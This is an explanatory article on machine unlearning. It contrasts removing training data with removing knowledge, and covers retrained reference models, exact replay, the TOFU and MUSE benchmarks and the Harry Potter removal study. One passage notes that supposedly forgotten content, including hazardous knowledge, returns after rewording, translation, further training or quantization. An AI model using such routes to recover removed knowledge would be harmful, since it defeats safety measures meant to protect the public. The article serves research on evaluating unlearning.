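# Removing training data versus removing knowledge or capabilities from AI models

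## What machine unlearning is asked to remove

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to remove something from a model after training. The target may be one person's records, a batch of mislabelled images, a copyrighted book, a tendency to produce abusive language, or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. Developers want to keep the model because training a large one is expensive, and one person's request rarely justifies discarding what the model learned from everybody else's data.

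"Machine unlearning" can refer to two different aims. Data removal means undoing the influence of a specified set of training examples on a model. Knowledge removal means making a model lack a body of knowledge or a skill, regardless of which documents it came from. Researchers disagree about which aim should keep the name "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve it for data removal and find other names for everything else. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour and call data removal "untraining".

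### How examples become parameters

A language model is a very large mathematical function. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that start out at random values. Training sets those values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next token, which may be a fragment of a word). The program measures the error, or loss, by how little probability the model gave to the word that really came next, and then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. In its simplest form, one step is

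θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(x; θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, x for the text, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

Training does not store the text as a separate record. Suppose one sentence in the training data gives a woman's phone number. Training on it changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and the next stretch of text changes the same parameters again. The size of each change also depends on θ_old, the parameter values produced by all the earlier text, so an engineer cannot look up what the sentence contributed and subtract it afterwards. A database would store the same number in a row, which a deletion command could erase without changing the other rows.

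*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, points out that a training dataset, unlike the model, can be treated like a database. Someone who finds the phone number in the dataset can delete it before training begins. After training, the direct way to remove its influence is to retrain from scratch on the edited dataset, which for a large model costs most of what the original training did. Much of the research on data removal looks for a cheaper way to get the same result. In this research, the forget set is the examples an unlearning method is given to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data.

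Training, as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, reduces error on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces error on the wider range of cases those examples came from. Developers want learning because it lets a model answer questions that aren't in the dataset. Models do memorise part of their training text almost word for word, but they are useful mostly because they generalise. A model that generalises well may therefore get an example right even if that example was not in its training data.

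### From search records to hazardous knowledge

Cao and Yang, both then at Columbia University, gave the field its name in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Bogen and colleagues trace the idea further back, to work more than two decades ago on "decremental learning" for support vector machines, a kind of classifier. Cao and Yang were concerned that systems use the data they collect to derive more data. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who used it to search for the television quiz "Jeopardy!". News about the programme then kept arriving on the owner's phone, even after he deleted the search from his history, because the system still held the preference it had inferred from the search. Cao and Yang called all the data derived from a record its "lineage", and argued that systems should be able to forget a record together with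 its lineage.

"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" (2015) gave privacy as the first reason for removing training data. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. The second reason was security, since an attacker who slips doctored examples into a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware until its owner removes those examples. The third was to let people remove incorrect data from a recommendation engine.

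Their technique suited the models of the time, because many simple learning algorithms depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. A basic spam filter, for instance, uses counts of how many spam messages contained each word, so one can remove a message's influence by lowering the relevant counts and recomputing the filter. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, Cao and Yang reported that retraining without one polluted sample took over a day, while their method took less than a second. The method does not carry over directly to today's language models, because the step-by-step training described above leaves no such set of sums from which to subtract an example. Their standard of success, that after forgetting a system should run "as if the data had never existed", has lasted better. A system could meet this standard for data removal and still work out the removed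 information from the remaining data.

The EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Article 17 gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, with exceptions. Many machine-learning researchers took this right to cover trained models too, a reading that lawyers still dispute, and set out to make erasure practical. It is hard to measure how far the regulation drove this research. Bogen and colleagues searched a large preprint server in December 2024 for papers on unlearning or "model forgetting" and found 810, of which 790 were from 2016 or later. Of those 790, 106 mentioned the regulation or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. More may mention them in the full texts, which the search did not cover. More than half of the 810 papers, 428, appeared in 2024.

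By then the models had changed. Unlearning may alter which answer a classifier picks, but the answer still comes from a fixed list. A generative model can produce any text or image, so people began to worry about its outputs as well as its training data, and the meaning of "unlearning" broadened. Triantafillou and colleagues list papers that use the word for removing toxic language, social biases, artistic styles, the Harry Potter books, and knowledge that could help develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Several of these requests don't specify any documents. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, states explicitly that a request to unlearn something from a language model need not identify any part of the training data, because the fact or ability may derive from records that nobody can list.

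### Three kinds of target

Bogen and colleagues sort the possible targets of unlearning into observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts. Three examples illustrate the differences: one person's phone number, a series of novels, and the knowledge needed to misuse biology.

Observed information is whatever is explicitly presented to the model during training. For example, the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" is observed information, as are the number itself and the set of all training examples that mention Susan. A forget set for this kind of information is at least easy to describe, although finding every copy of the number on every scraped web page is laborious and error-prone.

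Latent information is not stated in any training example, but someone can derive it or elicit it from the model using patterns the model has learned. Suppose one sentence in the data states that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party on Thursday, and another states that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Neither states that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but a model may well produce that conclusion. The conclusion may also be false, since Carlos might join the party by video call. Someone who wanted to remove Carlos's whereabouts from the model and searched the dataset for examples containing both "Carlos" and "Philadelphia" would find nothing to delete.

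Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that appear as coherent knowledge, abilities or skills. Bogen and colleagues give examples ranging from "Spiderman" and "Marie Curie" to "justice", gravity and mathematical reasoning. They place simple deductions and complex abilities at opposite ends of a spectrum, but admit that the boundary between deductions and concepts is arbitrary and decline to draw it. This concession is fair and does little harm, because the practical difficulty increases gradually along the same spectrum. The further a target is from anything written in a single document, the harder it is to identify which documents to remove.

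A single request to remove a novel can cover the whole range. The text of the Harry Potter books is observed information, and a publisher who wants it out of a model can supply an exact copy. But the training data of a large model will usually also contain reviews, plot summaries, fan fiction, interviews and school essays about the books. From these a model can learn who the characters are and how the story ends, and with enough of them it can probably describe a scene without having been trained on the original text. A request to remove the books could therefore mean removing only their text or removing this knowledge too. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a request to forget the novelist Stephen King, which might concern the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Each reading gives a different forget set, and some give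 no clear forget set.

Biology is the hardest of the three. Knowledge that could help somebody cause an outbreak is spread over textbooks, research papers, lecture notes and ordinary discussion of disease, and very little of it exists for a harmful purpose. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. People who make vaccines, for example, also need to understand how viruses spread. A developer can remove a particular paper from the dataset, but a safety team wants to remove an ability, and somebody has to decide where that ability begins. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the problem with explosives, asking whether a model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them. Nothing in the dataset settles this policy question, so two careful developers could draw the line in different places.

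### Removal and output suppression

When developers cannot turn a request into a list of documents, they mostly make the unwanted content less likely to appear in the model's output. Bogen and colleagues call this output suppression and distinguish it from removal. Most methods called unlearning for generative models are forms of suppression.

Removal applies to observed information. The surest method is to retrain the model without the forget set. Some methods organise training in advance so that less of it needs repeating, and others adjust the existing parameters and try to prove that the result is close to what retraining would have given. Removal is defined by specific examples, so it is limited to what the model learned from them. A model trained without Susan's sentence cannot have learned anything from that sentence, but it may still produce her number from what it knows about phone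 numbers in general, although any particular guess is unlikely.

One common suppression method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the training step, so that the loss on the forget set goes up and the model becomes less likely to produce that text. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity on certain topics until its answers are useless, replace one answer with another, or train the model to reply that it does not know. Still others leave the parameters alone and add a filter that blocks certain prompts or replies. Yoon and colleagues, who sort the literature in roughly this way, note that none of these approaches generally produces a model that matches one trained without the forget set.

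Gradient ascent causes most of the confusion because it takes a forget set and changes the parameters, so it looks like data removal. Xu and colleagues warn that changing the parameters does not by itself establish that anything has been removed. Studies cited by Yoon and colleagues support this warning. In these studies, supposedly forgotten content came back when researchers reworded or translated a question, trained the model a little further, or stored its parameters at lower precision to save memory. A model that had never been trained on the content should not recover it so easily.

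Suppression can still be an adequate substitute in some cases. If the publisher objects only to long quotations from the novels, a filter that reliably blocks them may be enough, although the filter has to contain enough information about the novels to recognise them. If Susan objects that a company used her data without consent, a filter doesn't address her objection, because the company would still be using a model that her data helped to shape. Neither remedy fits the biology case well. Suppression can leave the knowledge available to anyone who gets round it, and removal needs a list of documents.

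Data removal therefore has the clearer target and standard of success, but many of the most pressing safety requests are for knowledge removal. The two aims coincide if the forget set contains every training example that expresses a concept, as Triantafillou and colleagues observe. A developer could plausibly assemble such a set for Susan's phone number. For biology, it is unclear which examples the set would have to include, and a developer who removes a few hundred papers, even perfectly, still has to find out what the model learned from the rest of the training data.

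## Two definitions of the target: a set of documents, or everything that supports a concept

To judge whether a removal has worked, a developer needs a model to compare the result with. Triantafillou and colleagues define one for each aim. For data removal, it is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, called the retrained reference. For knowledge removal, it is a model trained from scratch without the full support set, which is all the training examples that express the concept or behaviour. The forget set may be only a sample of those examples.

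In symbols, let D be the training dataset, S the forget set and S_full the full support set. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the original model. The two targets are

data removal: A(D \ S)

knowledge removal: A(D \ S_full)

where the backslash means "without". Training is partly random, since the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary from run to run. Each target is therefore a range of possible models, some more probable than others, and a method succeeds if the models it produces are statistically indistinguishable from that range. For data removal, researchers usually make "indistinguishable" precise with two small numbers, ε and δ, that limit the difference. Triantafillou and colleagues leave the matter open for knowledge removal and call their definition a sketch.

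An unlearning method receives the same forget set under both definitions, but to remove knowledge it must generalize from that sample to whatever else should be removed, just as learning must generalize beyond the training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which data-removal methods failed badly when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples in a dataset, because those methods aren't designed to remove the influence of examples outside the forget set.

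### Circles and stars

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the two targets with a dataset drawn as shapes. The original model predicts every shape correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and a star, and the remaining data contain several more circles but fewer stars. After perfect data removal, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the remaining data, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect knowledge removal, where the concept is "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and still gets the other shapes right. For this last result, they explicitly assume that a model trained without any circles or stars would fail on all of them. A real model might work some of them out from other data.

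Two quantities determine what data removal does to a model's predictions. Self-influence, or the memorisation score, is how much more likely a model is to get an example right because that example was in its training data. Cross-influence is how much training on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Triantafillou and colleagues describe three outcomes:

- If the forget set has low self-influence and low cross-influence, nothing changes. One more report of a famous election result would probably be like this.
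- If it has high self-influence but low cross-influence, the model fails on the forget set and nowhere else. A phone number that appears on a single web page is a likely case.
- If both are high, the model fails on the forget set and also does worse on other examples. This could happen with the only document that explains the rules of an obscure game, since the model would then also misjudge games it had never read about.

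The last outcome means that removing data can also remove some of a model's general ability. Yoon and colleagues call such an ability a "derived capability" and give the example of a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions written by another company's model without permission. If the new model gets better at mathematics in general, removing the influence of those solutions also removes whatever part of the improvement a model trained without them would lack. A model that only refused to answer the copied problems would keep that part of the improvement.

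### Where the targets part

The two targets are the same when the forget set contains every document that supports the concept. They differ most when it contains only a few of those documents and the model has not memorised them. Suppose a safety team collects fifty sets of virology lecture notes, each of which repeats what thousands of other documents teach. A model trained without the fifty would be much like the original, so data removal requires no change to the model. Knowledge removal requires a large change, because its target is a model that never saw the thousands of other documents either.

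Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point about differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model. Removing one example's influence from such a model requires no change, but the model may still have learned the example's subject well, and removing that knowledge would require changing the model substantially.

Triantafillou and colleagues' claim about unmemorised examples needs to account for how many related examples are removed together. Suppose ten articles report the same fact and any nine of them are enough to teach it. Each article then has a memorisation score near zero, because a model trained without it still gets the fact right. But if all ten are in the forget set, the retrained reference model has never seen the fact and may well get it wrong. Low scores for individual examples therefore justify leaving the model alone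 only if enough other support for the fact remains in the data. They acknowledge this for differential privacy, where the guarantee weakens as the forget set grows, but they do not attach the same condition to the general claim.

### Two proposals for one word

Yoon and colleagues accept the retrained reference as the target of data removal. They want to reserve "unlearning" for that aim because the word already implies a guarantee. If a company announces that it has unlearned some data, people may reasonably conclude that the model now resembles one that was never trained on it.

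They name the other methods by intent: suppression for gradient ascent and similar methods, obfuscation for scrambling the model's internal activity, editing for replacing one answer with another, refusal for training the model to decline, and inference-time interventions for filters and similar controls. They admit that the categories overlap. *SoK* (2025), a survey that divides methods into removal-intended and suppression-intended, classifies gradient ascent differently, as a typical removal-intended method.

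Researchers disagree more substantially about whether knowledge removal has an objective standard. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a matter of policy, because somebody has to decide what the model should no longer say. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? They think developers cannot answer this from the training data, and should judge such a removal by whether the model complies with the chosen policy. Triantafillou and colleagues again use a retrained model as the standard, but with more data left out. They count the removal of dangerous knowledge as a clear case of unlearning, whereas Yoon and colleagues describe a leading benchmark for it as a measure of capability suppression.

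This disagreement is over whether anybody can list the full support set without making a policy decision. Once somebody has listed it, the support set is a precisely specified set of training examples, and a model that matches one trained without those examples also satisfies Yoon and colleagues' definition.

One objection to Triantafillou and colleagues' proposal is that the field already distinguishes "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that these terms could describe either what a developer feeds into a method or what the method achieves. Feeding in ten documents may change nothing, remove the influence of those ten, or remove a whole concept, and people could call all three "data unlearning". Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, consider such qualifiers a reasonable compromise, provided that each one comes with an explicit guarantee and a model for comparison.

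The other objection is that researchers don't need common terms if every paper states clearly which problem it studies. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that coordinating a large literature would be hard, but expect shared terms to help researchers choose suitable tests and learn from one another's results. They offer little direct evidence for this prediction. But the objection assumes that papers state their problem clearly, and Yoon and colleagues describe papers that present their goal as deleting data and then report mainly that the model has stopped answering certain questions.

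Knowledge removal may cover several different problems. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tried to remove dangerous knowledge and toxic language from four models with seven to eight billion parameters each. Their training objective for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for an objective designed for toxicity. The evidence is modest, since their dangerous-knowledge method also did badly on one of the four models. It suggests that different targets need different methods, though all the targets could still be defined in the same way.

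### Who decides what supports a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set does not determine which concept it represents. Ten passages from the Harry Potter novels are a sample of those novels, but also of children's fantasy, boarding-school stories and English fiction. Each concept has its own full support set and therefore its own target. The ten passages alone do not identify the concept the developer intends, so someone has to name it.

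Naming a concept does not settle which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues consider a developer who wants to remove Spiderman from an image generator. The developer could remove every copyrighted picture of the character from the training data, but the model could still learn what he looks like from photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. The developer could instead remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well prevent pictures of Spiderman, but it would remove far more than intended. Bogen and colleagues call such choices difficult, if not arbitrary. Two developers who chose differently could each remove exactly what they had targeted and still end up with models that behave differently.

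Many people who work on language models have never seen the training data. They start from a model that another organisation trained and assemble their own forget set, which may include documents that were never in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that their definition could be broadened to allow this. Even so, researchers in this position cannot list the full support set or train a model without it, so the target exists only in principle.

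Triantafillou and colleagues also limit their definition to concepts that have a well-defined set of examples. They exclude general capabilities such as edge detection (finding the boundaries between regions of an image), and accept that removing these may require a different definition. Almost any photograph could help teach edge detection, so there is no natural subset to leave out, and excluding every photograph that contributes might leave hardly any dataset.

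The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves unclear whether the definition covers the most important safety cases. Knowledge of a particular toxin has fairly clear boundaries, and a specialist could probably find most of the documents that discuss it. The ability to plan an experiment and work out why it failed is more like edge detection, because a model could learn it from chemistry, cookery, software manuals and much else. Someone trying to make a weapon might need both the knowledge and the ability. Triantafillou and colleagues list dangerous knowledge and capabilities among the uses of unlearning, but they don't say which are specific enough for the definition to apply.

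### The text of a novel, or its hero

Copyright claims can call for either kind of removal. United States law protects original expression, such as a particular paragraph or image, but not the ideas and facts in it. For a novel, this suggests removing only the text. But courts also ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and a generated picture can be too close to Mickey Mouse without reproducing any single training image. A rights holder who objects to such pictures is objecting to the model's knowledge of the character. Bogen and colleagues warn that preventing every such picture might also mean removing other cartoon mice that don't infringe any copyright.

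The best-known early attempt to remove a novel from a language model pursued both aims without separating them. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to remove the Harry Potter books from Meta's Llama 2. Their stated objective was to imitate a model retrained without the books. They reported removing the books in about one hour of processor time, compared with the 184,000 hours used to train the model.

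"Who's Harry Potter?" rejects gradient ascent because penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" may damage its grasp of "my name is" instead of its knowledge of the novels. The paper instead trains the model towards a plausible alternative, called the generic prediction, and combines two ways of finding it.

One was to train a copy of the model further on the books. The copy becomes keener on words that belong to Harry Potter, so the words whose scores rise are the ones to avoid. For each possible next word, they computed

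v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline)

where v_baseline is the original model's score for the word, v_reinforced is the further-trained copy's score, and α sets the strength of the correction. The other was to have GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest replacements. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball", and there were about 1,500 such terms in all. Eldan and Russinovich ran the altered text through the original model, recorded its predictions and corrected them with the formula. They then trained the model to make those predictions when it read the unaltered text.

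For this procedure, Eldan and Russinovich supplemented 2.1 million tokens of the novels with a million tokens of artificially generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. They described the goal as making the model forget the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", and took as their guide a model that does not know who Harry Potter is. A model retrained without the novels would almost certainly know who he is, because so much other text on the web discusses him. Eldan and Russinovich recognised that their method might also remove what the model had learned from the Wikipedia article, but called this an unwanted side effect that further training could repair.

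When asked who Harry Potter is, the altered model replied that he was a British actor, writer and director. This is a success if the aim is to remove the character, but a failure if the aim is to imitate a model trained on everything except the books. The model also still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich pointed out that none of the leaks they found, including this one, required having read the novels, which is a good defence if the aim is to remove the data but not if it is to remove the knowledge.

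Their main measure was a familiarity score, based on how much knowledge of the books the model revealed when continuing 300 prompts. It fell from 0.290 to 0.007, with only small losses on general benchmarks. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, later examined the released model and measured a smaller drop, of 77%. They suspected that the score favored the method, since a model can lower it just by avoiding Harry Potter vocabulary. On trivia questions, the altered model did about as well as the original, and slightly better on short answers. For easy questions, they could also read the correct answer from its internal activity as accurately as from the original's. The unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The films arguably belong to the full support set for Harry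 Potter, but most English mythology does not.

Lynch and colleagues had no model trained without the books for comparison. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built one in *MUSE*. They began with a model that had not originally been trained on the novels, then trained one copy on the novels and a fan encyclopaedia, and another on the encyclopaedia alone. They tested a variant of Eldan and Russinovich's method that corrects the model's predictions while it generates text. The scores below measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

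| Model | Continuing passages from the novels | Answering questions about the novels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels and the encyclopaedia | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| The same model with the variant applied | 18.0 | 55.7 |
| Trained on the encyclopaedia alone | 14.3 | 28.9 |

The variant brought recitation close to the level of the model that had never trained on the novels, but it barely affected the answers to questions, so it fell short even as data removal. Lee and colleagues suggest that an author may want a model neither to recite a book nor to retain facts from it, yet in their test they keep the fan encyclopaedia. The model trained on the encyclopaedia alone still scored 28.9 on the questions, so even a method that matched it exactly would not fully satisfy such an author.

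## Retraining without the data as the standard of success

MUSE measured how far the Harry Potter method fell short by comparing its results with a model trained on the fan encyclopaedia without the novels. That model is a small example of a retrained reference. To build one, a developer lists the documents to remove, deletes every copy from the training data, and runs the same training procedure on what remains. The developer then gives the retrained model and the unlearned model the same prompts and compares their answers, or the probabilities they assign to possible answers. If the documents were part of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, retraining has to start from random parameters. If they were used only in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage on a smaller dataset, retraining can start from the model saved just before that stage.

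Because training is partly random, the standard is a range of retrained models. Suppose a developer removes the only biography of an obscure writer and retrains five times, varying only the random choices made during training. When asked where the writer was born, the five models might name five different wrong cities. An unlearned model that names a sixth city matches none of them but may still be typical of what retraining produces. Yoon and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining. This is rarely possible for large models, so most research accepts a distance between the distributions up to some tolerance, and some methods come with a proof that they stay within it. Researchers may measure the distance using the models' parameters or their answers. Either way, they compare unlearned models with retrained ones, so a large change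 from the original model is not by itself evidence of success.

### Exact retraining at lower cost

Some developers can avoid retraining from scratch if they prepare for deletion beforehand. The best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each shard alone. Within a shard, the developer adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the parameters after each slice. To answer a query, the system combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Each document affects only one model, so the developer can delete it by going back to the copy saved before its slice and retraining that model from there without the document.

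The result exactly matches a retrained collection of smaller models, which may behave differently from one large model trained on all the remaining data. Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, which can make it less accurate. The developer also has to store the saved copies and run several models for every query. The method saves less computation when deletion requests are spread across the data. With twenty shards, deleting one document means retraining at most a twentieth of the system. Deleting twenty documents scattered at random would affect about thirteen shards on average, and deleting several hundred would almost certainly affect all of them.

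*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and ordinary training, but records the training run in enough detail to repeat it. For every small batch of examples, a log notes which examples it contained and in what order, the random seed, the size of the training step, and which update the batch contributed to. The developer also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and of the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns errors into parameter changes. When a deletion request arrives, the developer removes the examples from the stored data, loads a checkpoint saved before training reached the first of them, and replays the run from there. The program replaces each deleted example with a dummy that adds nothing to the loss, so everything else happens in its original order.

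Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that kept the same examples in storage but gave them zero weight. The two runs produced bit-for-bit identical models and optimiser states. This held for a model with 160 million parameters under four patterns of deletion, for one with 2.8 billion after random deletion of 5% of its examples, and for a Llama model of the one-billion class after deletion of 400 of its 4,000 examples. The two runs shared most of their code, so an error in that code could have gone unnoticed. All the experiments used one graphics processor with fixed software, and all of them continued training an existing model. The method can only be applied to a model whose developer kept such a log, and whether it would work for pretraining spread over thousands of processors is unknown.

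Exactness did not make deletion cheap. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. The reason is that a replay has to begin before the earliest deleted example. If m deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

m / (m + 1)

even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. One deleted example therefore costs half the run on average, and twenty cost about 95% of it. The method saves most when all the examples came late. In one such case with the smallest model, the replay covered 41% of the training steps.

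The experiments on the smallest model also showed that "trained without the data" can describe more than one procedure. Abdullah X left out the same examples in two other ways, by shortening the batches that had contained them and by regrouping the remaining examples into full batches. All three procedures used the same remaining data, but the two alternatives ended with different parameters from the replay. None of the three is the uniquely correct retraining. Anyone who claims an exact match therefore has to specify which procedure the result matches, and anyone who compares distributions has to specify the training procedure that generates them.

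### Comparing answers, membership and earlier knowledge

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, makes the reference model practical to train by using invented facts. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, who could not have appeared in any pretraining document. A researcher fine-tunes one model on all the authors, then uses an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The reference is a second model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

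For each question about a removed author, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to a correct answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong alternatives. This produces one set of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the reference model. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU calls this p-value "forget quality", and a high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

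A high value is weaker evidence than the name suggests. The 1% task removes two authors, so the test covers only forty questions and could easily miss a real difference. The test also measures variation across questions within one pair of models, while the formal definition concerns variation across many retrained models. A low value can mislead too. When Abdullah X scored the exactly replayed Llama model against TOFU's official reference, its forget quality was about 0.00000004, which would normally count as a clear failure. The official reference came from a different training run, so the test may have detected the difference between the two runs. Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting, partly because the experiment did not establish how much the model had learned about the authors. A reference is informative only if it shares the original model's training recipe.

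MUSE, a benchmark by Shi, Lee and colleagues, adds a test based on membership inference, which tries to infer from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Such an attack might look for passages that the model predicts unusually well. If the attack detects the removed books more easily in the unlearned model than in the retrained one, some of their influence remains. MUSE calls this difference privacy leakage, and it is zero when the attack does equally well on both models. Negative values mean too little removal, and positive values mean that the books are harder to detect than in the retrained model.

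Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, applied this test to a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on twenty-nine books, four of which they then tried to remove. They compared existing methods with one of their own, called model state arithmetic. It takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, fine-tunes that checkpoint on the forget set, and subtracts the resulting change from the final model:

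θ_unlearned = θ_final − α (θ_1 − θ_0)

where θ_0 is the checkpoint, θ_1 is the checkpoint after fine-tuning, and α sets how much of the change to subtract. Among the existing methods, gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other text. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is a more restrained relative of gradient ascent that measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the chosen material.

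| Model | Recitation of the removed books | Success of a membership attack (0.5 is chance) | Privacy leakage (0 is a match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 1.00 | −100 |
| Retrained without the four books | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 1.00 | −99.9 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.55 | −17.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.50 | −9.5 |
| Model state arithmetic, latest checkpoint | 0.16 | 0.37 | 14.7 |

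After NPO, the model recited the books about as little as the retrained model did, but the attack still identified them perfectly. NPO would therefore have passed a test that measured only recitation. None of the methods matched the retrained model on every measure.

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, asked whether knowledge that a model had before training on bad documents comes back once those documents are removed. They tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters on 1,051 facts about fifty famous people, and it got 65.8% right. They then trained it on 3,000 generated passages containing false versions of the facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. The model from before this training serves as the reference, so no model has to be retrained to provide one.

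The passages did more damage when they mixed unrelated true statements in with the false facts. Passages containing only false facts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, while those with the largest number of unrelated true statements lowered it by 21.4 points, to 44.5%. From there, gradient ascent reduced accuracy further, to 38.0%, but NPO raised it to 63.9%. In another version of the experiment, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the model got wrong because of the false passages. After gradient ascent, the model gave the right answer to 21% of these and a new wrong answer to 66%. After NPO, it gave the right answer to 73%.

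NPO had no access to the correct facts, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge while it was giving false answers. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to undo bad data, but it also suggests that training a model to say something false about a subject can leave the true knowledge recoverable. But when the researchers instead put the names of five of the famous people into unrelated encyclopaedia passages, for example by replacing every "John" with "Nelson Mandela", accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and no method restored it. NPO's success may also depend on the set-up. On a closely related Llama model, *Revisiting the Past* reports that NPO raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 48.5%, against a reference of 64.8%, while model state arithmetic reached 64.0%. In the earlier work, training on the false passages and unlearning changed the same small set of added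 parameters, which could have made the damage easier to reverse.

### When a lower score is worse

Yoon and colleagues object that many evaluations treat every wrong answer about the forget set as progress, even though a retrained model would not get everything wrong. It may still give a partly correct or reasonable answer, based on the remaining data and the usual form of answers to such questions. A model that refuses every question scores lower on the forget set than one that gives such answers, but it behaves less like the retrained model.

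In the TOFU results in *Revisiting the Past*, the original model scored 0.71 on a measure of word overlap with the true answers about removed authors, and the retrained model scored 0.37. RMU scored 0.14, well below the retrained model, though it would rank best if lower scores were always better. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer most resembled the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false ones. RMU avoided the true answer for 92% of the questions but resembled the retrained model for only 8%. The best version of model state arithmetic resembled the retrained model for 45%.

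Overshooting matters less if a publisher only wants the model to stop quoting its text. For a claim of data removal, overshooting and undershooting are both errors, since either leaves the model different from one that never had the data. TOFU and MUSE provide a retrained model for comparison, but researchers don't always use it. Yoon and colleagues note that some later papers run TOFU without its retrained model, and that MUSE itself scores recitation and question answering on the assumption that less is better.

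### Two training orders, one reference

Developers now train language models in stages, with a different dataset for each, and the order of the stages affects what the model learns. The comparison so far covers only the effect of which data the model had. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) show that this dependence on order is a serious obstacle for local unlearning, meaning any method that uses only the gradients (the directions of parameter change) computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and basic NPO are both local.

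Their theorem concerns linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a parameter and adding up the results. The model has so many parameters that different settings can fit the data about equally well. One copy trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on B and then on A. Each stage fits the new data while penalising movement away from the previous parameters, so with probability one the two copies end up slightly different. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. If Δ_t is the difference between their parameters after t steps, subtracting one copy's update from the other's gives

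Δ_t = (I + M) Δ_(t−1), so Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ_0

with M = (2η/k) XᵀX. Here X holds the inputs of the k examples in the forget set, η is the step size, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The correct answers in the forget set cancel out in the subtraction. At every step, M enlarges whatever part of the difference lies in directions that the forget set covers. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

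C (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the step size. This is exponential growth. If ρ were 0.1, for example, the bound would become nearly 14,000 times larger over fifty steps. Two models that far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model, so at least one of them must fail.

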